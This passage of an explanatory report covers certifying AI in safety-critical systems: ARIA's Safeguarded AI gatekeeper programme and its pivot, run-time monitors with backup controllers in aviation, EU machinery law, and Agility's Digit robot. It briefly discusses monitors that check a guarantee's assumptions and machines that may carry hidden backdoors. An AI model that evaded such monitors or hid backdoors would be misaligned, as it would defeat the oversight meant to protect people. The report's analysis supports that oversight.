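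The battery example has a gap of this kind. In its world model, the battery can supply power indefinitely. A battery that stores 400 megawatt-hours would be empty after covering a steady 300-megawatt shortage for about 80 minutes. The checker would still accept the certificate because every step in it is correct.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. He expects that a guarantee would need continuous physical inspection.

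Ammann proposes using cryptography to confirm that a certificate belongs to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. This can work well for the controller, because an operator can compute a digital fingerprint of the installed software and compare it with that of the certified version. But someone still has to measure whether the battery can deliver 400 MW after ten years of use, because the fingerprints only cover the software.

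The monitor is a further safeguard because the guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and the monitor checks some of them. This weakens the argument, made in another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that monitoring would be pointless if the system really had a guarantee. The same commenter finds it absurd to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. The battery example shows that they can be in a simple case, but nobody can settle the question for a complicated physical system without trying to build an overapproximation of it.

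### ARIA's original plan

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) set out the original thesis of ARIA's programme. One part of the programme would develop a language for world models, specifications and certificates, along with the software to check them. A machine-learning part would train AI to use these tools, and an applications part would test the results in safety-critical settings. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the approach in at least one area by the end of the programme, and that suggestions included grid balancing and supply chains.

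The demonstration also had a political purpose. If a gatekeeper could deliver valuable results safely, governments and companies might agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers instead of giving the public direct access.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire many of the skills the programme had planned to develop, so paying a dedicated team to develop them seemed much less valuable than it had at the start. He also thought ARIA would more likely than not select none of the teams competing for the main machine-learning grant. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the machine-learning work to the tools.

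This decision partly answers Dickson's prediction that AI would not help enough until it was too late. But Dickson already accepted that AI could help find proofs. His doubts were mainly about modelling the world and writing specifications, and faster progress in programming and mathematics is only indirect evidence about those.

In 2026 ARIA also moved the applications part towards cybersecurity and cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems. Projects from the first round could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few. ARIA explained that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available. Companies did make it openly available, which removed much of the reason to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann added that international agreement on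 gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

Software offered quicker results, which Dalrymple wanted because he expected AI to change society sooner. He pointed out that researchers get feedback faster in information technology. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The demonstration would then be about protecting the grid from attackers, and no longer about using AI to control it.

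Cybersecurity also had a precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. This is strong evidence that proofs can protect the software inside a physical machine, but it does not show that anyone can prove how the helicopter will fly. Dickson drew the same distinction with the Mars lander.

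ARIA's programme page reports no results from a certified controller on a grid, in a vehicle or in a clinical trial. The applied project it describes in most detail is on medicine supply chains. The SAILS team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. This work is useful preparation for a gatekeeper, but it does not test whether a certificate would keep a real supply chain safe.

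ARIA's change of direction is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work in physical systems. ARIA did not report that a physical demonstration had failed, and most of its reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the choices of companies and governments. Its preference for software suggests, though, that physical demonstrations would have taken longer. By cancelling the second round, ARIA also gave up the most direct way to find out whether Dickson or Ammann is right about systems such as grids.

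The revised thesis keeps physical systems as a later goal. It describes a learned main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour would carry a certificate. Possible uses include energy and transport. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year.

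## What standards and law require of the certified component

ARIA's gatekeeper places trust in a small proof checker, so nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Authorities that approve aircraft, factory machines and robots face a similar choice about where to place trust. They can require evidence about the learned policy itself, or leave the policy largely unexamined and require evidence about whatever protects people from it. The second option is easier if the protective part can do its job without machine learning.

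### An uncertified function inside a certified frame

Developers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran, because code that no test reached may do something the requirements don't call for.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why requirements tracing and code coverage don't work for a neural network. Nobody can trace anything in the network's source code to a requirement. Most of that code is a loop of multiplications and additions, so a single camera image may run nearly all of it. The parameters determine the behaviour that matters, but code coverage doesn't measure them.

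ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, allows untrusted software, termed a "complex function", to be used with monitors and a switch to a backup, as in the Simplex architecture. The developer must produce full evidence for the monitors, the switch and the backup, but not for the complex function. A 2021 edition extended the practice to aircraft systems in general.

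Cofer says the goal is for the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept that a developer can keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. This is reasonable for the same reason that the Simplex proof still holds after retraining.

Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace tried the arrangement on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Three monitors made their own estimates with conventional algorithms. One added up velocities from satellite positioning, another looked for the painted line with edge detection, and the third added up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector used the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal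 specifications, with a proof that both components were correct.

The inertial monitor was the last resort because its position error grows quickly. If a sensor overstates sideways acceleration by 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimated position will be wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

The option to slow down reduces unnecessary stops. Suppose the aircraft is heading 3 degrees away from the centreline at 10 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 1.3 metres sideways while braking. At half the speed it drifts only 0.3 metres, so it can safely continue much closer to the edge while estimates from the network or the monitors improve.

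To provoke errors, the team trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Low sun could mislead both the network and the edge detector, since they use camera images, but it would not affect the satellite or inertial monitors.

Cofer raises the harder problem of whether anyone can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. This is possible on a runway because the danger depends on one distance, which several simple instruments can measure. A monitor to keep a Waymo taxi out of closed freeway lanes would need to recognise the closure, which no simple instrument does.

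### European guidance on the learned part

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also working on the other option, which is to approve a learned component based on sufficient evidence about it. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes evidence that would require developers to justify how they selected and labelled their data, show that the data represent the conditions of use, test the model's robustness, and monitor its performance in service. This evidence would not prove that a property holds for every possible input.

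EASA classifies AI by the level of human involvement. Level 1 AI assists its users, Level 2 AI acts automatically under their oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned policy that flew an aircraft alone would be Level 3.

The guidance for Level 3 is new and unfinished. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covered Levels 1 and 2. A proposed third issue, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). The consultation on it ended on 12 August.

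Concept papers are not binding. EASA began the rulemaking in November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, that proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's September paper still describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

Manufacturers would also need an agreed engineering method. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE is writing one, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due six months later. A company that has trained a flight controller by trial and error in simulation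 therefore has no finished standard to follow yet.

EASA writes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. The statement concerns tools such as those used in engineering or maintenance, not flight controllers, but the same reasoning underlies F3269.

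### Self-evolving safety components in EU machinery law

For most machinery sold in the European Union, the manufacturer assesses its own product and declares that it meets the law. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, removes that option for some uses of machine learning. (The regulation originally gave 14 January, and a correction changed the date. An amendment in 2024 added procedures for emergencies in the internal market and does not concern machine learning.)

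The regulation always requires an outside assessment for a short list of products. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such a system built in, for which the assessment covers only that system.

The assessor must be a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. The manufacturer can choose between three procedures:

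- The notified body examines a sample of the design, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it.
- The notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's whole quality system, from design to final testing.
- The notified body examines each individual machine.

Following a published European standard does not exempt the manufacturer, as it can for some other high-risk machines such as certain saws and presses.

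The legal requirements for a learned component depend on whether it is used to "ensure safety functions". Suppose a learned policy plans a warehouse robot's route, while a laser scanner and a conventional circuit stop the robot when anything comes too close. The policy can be completely opaque, because the scanner and the circuit perform the safety function. If the manufacturer replaces the scanner with a network that recognises people, the network performs the safety function, and a notified body must be involved. The law therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the protective part.

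"Self-evolving" is less clear. It plainly covers a detector that keeps learning on the factory floor, but many manufacturers would train a network, freeze its parameters and sell it. A manufacturer might argue that such a detector does not evolve, because its learned behaviour no longer changes. However, the reasons for wanting an outside assessment, such as opacity and dependence on data, apply just as much to a frozen detector.

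The regulation also forbids self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it requires that the machine be correctable at any time. A conventional safety circuit can enforce a fixed boundary on movement.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of duties. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI safety component as high-risk if a listed product law, such as machinery law, requires an outside assessment of the product. High-risk systems need risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has since revised the Act, so a manufacturer has to check how the current texts of both laws fit together. The Act's requirements apply to aircraft through aviation's own rules instead, which is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act.

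### Safety circuits that ignore the AI

Industrial robots relied on separate safety controllers long before these laws. A light curtain or laser scanner monitors the area around the robot, and when someone enters, the safety controller, which has its own integrity level, cuts power to the motors. The brakes, which are held open by electricity, then spring shut. The safety controller doesn't use the robot's plans or camera images, so a fault in the AI cannot prevent it from stopping the robot.

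Certifiers like this arrangement because they can analyse it completely. It has few parts, each with a known failure rate, and losing power has the same result as a deliberate stop. In the terms used for the delivery robot, standing still with the brakes on is an invariant set, and the machine stays in it without a working computer.

A walking robot has no such state while it is on its feet, because its motors must work continuously to keep it standing. If the circuit cuts their power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the circuit was meant to protect. The top of a rigid 1.8-metre pole tipping over from upright hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would fold as it fell, so the speed would differ, but it could hit anyone within a distance equal to its height.

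Agility, an American company, ran into this problem with its humanoid robot Digit. Agility's *Built for the Real World* recounts that an early version relied on a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell when communication with it failed.

Agility next added a safety controller inside the robot, with a "category 1" stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, while a category 1 stop cuts it only after the machine has come to a controlled halt. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

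This is safer, but the certifier now also has to trust that the battery, motors, balance sensors and balancing software will all work throughout the stop. If a learned policy does the balancing, that policy is part of the safety function, which can therefore no longer be a circuit independent of the AI.

Agility concluded that these measures were not enough to guarantee people's safety. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), all earlier models had to work behind physical barriers. A test laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety regulator approved one of them in a customer's production line, according to Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*. This approval is independent evidence, but it is for a machine that relied mainly on a physical barrier to protect people.

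### Digit 5 and the missing robot standard

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. If it detects someone at a distance, it moves away or waits for them to pass. If the person comes very close, it can bend its legs and sit down, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. A seated robot can lose power without toppling from its full height, so sitting gives Digit something close to the resting state that wheeled robots already have.

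The robot must still reach that state in time. Safety engineers often assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If Digit took 0.3 seconds to detect someone and 2 seconds to sit, the person would cover about 3.7 metres. The robot would therefore have to detect people at 5.5 metres to be seated before they came within 1.8 metres. If it starts to sit only when someone is very close, that person's safety depends on the robot keeping its balance as it sits.

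No finished international standard specifies what a certifier should require of the certified component. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. TecnoAndroid reports that a committee was still reviewing it in September 2026 and that 89 member countries would then vote on it. Agility is helping to write the standard and a related American technical report.

Another unfinished document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, concerns AI in safety functions of any kind. It is meant to supply binding requirements, which the existing report on the subject, ISO/IEC TR 5469, does not set. Agility, which also contributes to this specification, wants it to include the principles that developers should measure how well the AI performs, including how well they can detect its failures, and should keep monitoring it after deployment for conditions nobody anticipated.

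Digit 5 will therefore reach customers at about the same time as the rules for judging it, or earlier. When Agility Robotics shortened its name to Agility, it said it was on track to deliver a humanoid in 2026 that could share space with people. Koetsier (2026), in the later *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, gives 2027 as the shipping date.

### What inspectors have assessed in Halos

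Agility needs to certify the human detection function, which runs on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer. The computer is part of Halos for Robotics, a safety platform that NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June. The platform also includes an operating system, a device that connects sensors, and software for using cameras mounted around a workplace.

| Item | Status in NVIDIA's announcement | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
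| Thor chip and Halos Core, the base software | Inspected against ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles | TÜV SÜD |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection | Inspection of readiness for certification in progress | TÜV Rheinland |
| NVIDIA's own inspection laboratory | Accredited to evaluate robotic AI systems | ANAB, an American accreditation board |
| Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity | Preparation in NVIDIA's laboratory planned, then final certification | An outside certifier |

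In its technical blog, NVIDIA writes that assessments by the two TÜV organisations confirm compliance for both vehicles and robots, but in its press release it describes the robotics inspection as still under way. The more cautious statement in the press release is the better guide to what customers could rely on in June.

Much of the platform deals with faulty hardware. IGX Thor contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically separate from the main processors. More than 22,000 mechanisms across the chip check for faults. One version of the software also uses a hypervisor to separate the AI from safety-critical programs, as does the single-chip design that Nesti and colleagues tested on a rover.

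These measures reduce the risk that a broken circuit or a frozen program disables the detector, but a network can still miss a crouching worker when the hardware works as designed.

For functions in constant use, the second-lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. If a robot meets ten people an hour and its detector recognises 99.99% of them in time, it misses about one person every 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as that limit allows. The standard does not apply the limit to design errors, which it controls by prescribing how engineers must work. A missed detection is hard to treat as either a hardware failure or a design error, because no part has broken and no engineer has made an identifiable mistake, so TS 22440 has to address it.

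NVIDIA has a large part in filling this gap. The company says it convenes the work on both IEC 61508 and TS 22440 and contributes to ISO 25785-1. It also sells the computer and runs the laboratory that prepares customers for certification. Standards committees need people who understand the technology, and outside organisations still issue the certificates. But a supplier with these roles can favour evidence its own products provide easily, such as fault detection in chips, over evidence that is harder for it to produce, such as measurements of how often a system fails to detect people. The other committee members and the certifiers would have to push for those measurements.

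### Should AI perform a safety function at all?

Some safety engineers would refuse to certify such a detector. Michael Bearman takes this position in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an article in the workplace safety magazine EHS Today, but he accepts that AI can make warehouses more efficient.

The technical case for keeping AI out of the certified component is strong where conventional sensors suffice. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so it works equally well for a tall man, a child or someone in an unusual costume, without having to recognize them as people. Its manufacturer can specify the smallest object it can detect and from how far away, and an inspector can test both. A neural network has no comparable specification, because its failures depend on how the scene in front of it differs from its training images.

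Supporters of AI answer that the scanner is useless in open spaces because it cannot tell people from objects. A robot that stops for everything within 5 metres cannot get down an aisle lined with pallets, so it has to distinguish pallets from people to keep moving past one and stop for the other. NVIDIA argues that traditional safety methods cannot work once robots operate outside cages and that AI-driven safety is "the key". Claims Journal quotes Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls.

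Both companies sell products that depend on this argument. It establishes a need but doesn't show that AI meets it. If neither kind of detector is good enough for a particular aisle, the safe choice is to keep people and robots apart there.

A conventional scanner could stop the robot for anything inside a small zone, while a network detected people farther away and slowed the robot early. A network error would then delay the robot, but the scanner would still act before contact. This arrangement suits wheeled robots, which stop within a short distance, better than Digit, because Digit's zone would have to be large enough for it to sit down safely. Cutting detection time to 0.1 seconds and sitting time to 0.5 seconds would reduce the required distance from 5.5 metres to about 2.8. A faster way of getting down could therefore help certification as much as a better detector.

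Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. Koetsier reports that it is working with FORT Robotics, a safety company, on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately and on systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. A wall camera can show a person hidden from Digit behind a shelf. But if a network similar to Digit's processes the camera's images, both networks may fail to detect the same crouching worker. The design also has to handle a lost connection safely, because one caused an earlier Digit to fall.

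Operating experience could eventually help settle the dispute. Digit has logged more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about detecting people in the open. To show fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours at 95% confidence, Agility would need about 3 million hours without one. Five hundred robots working 20 hours a day would accumulate those hours in 300 days. They would have to work among people or realistic substitutes for all that time before anyone knew whether the detector was good enough.
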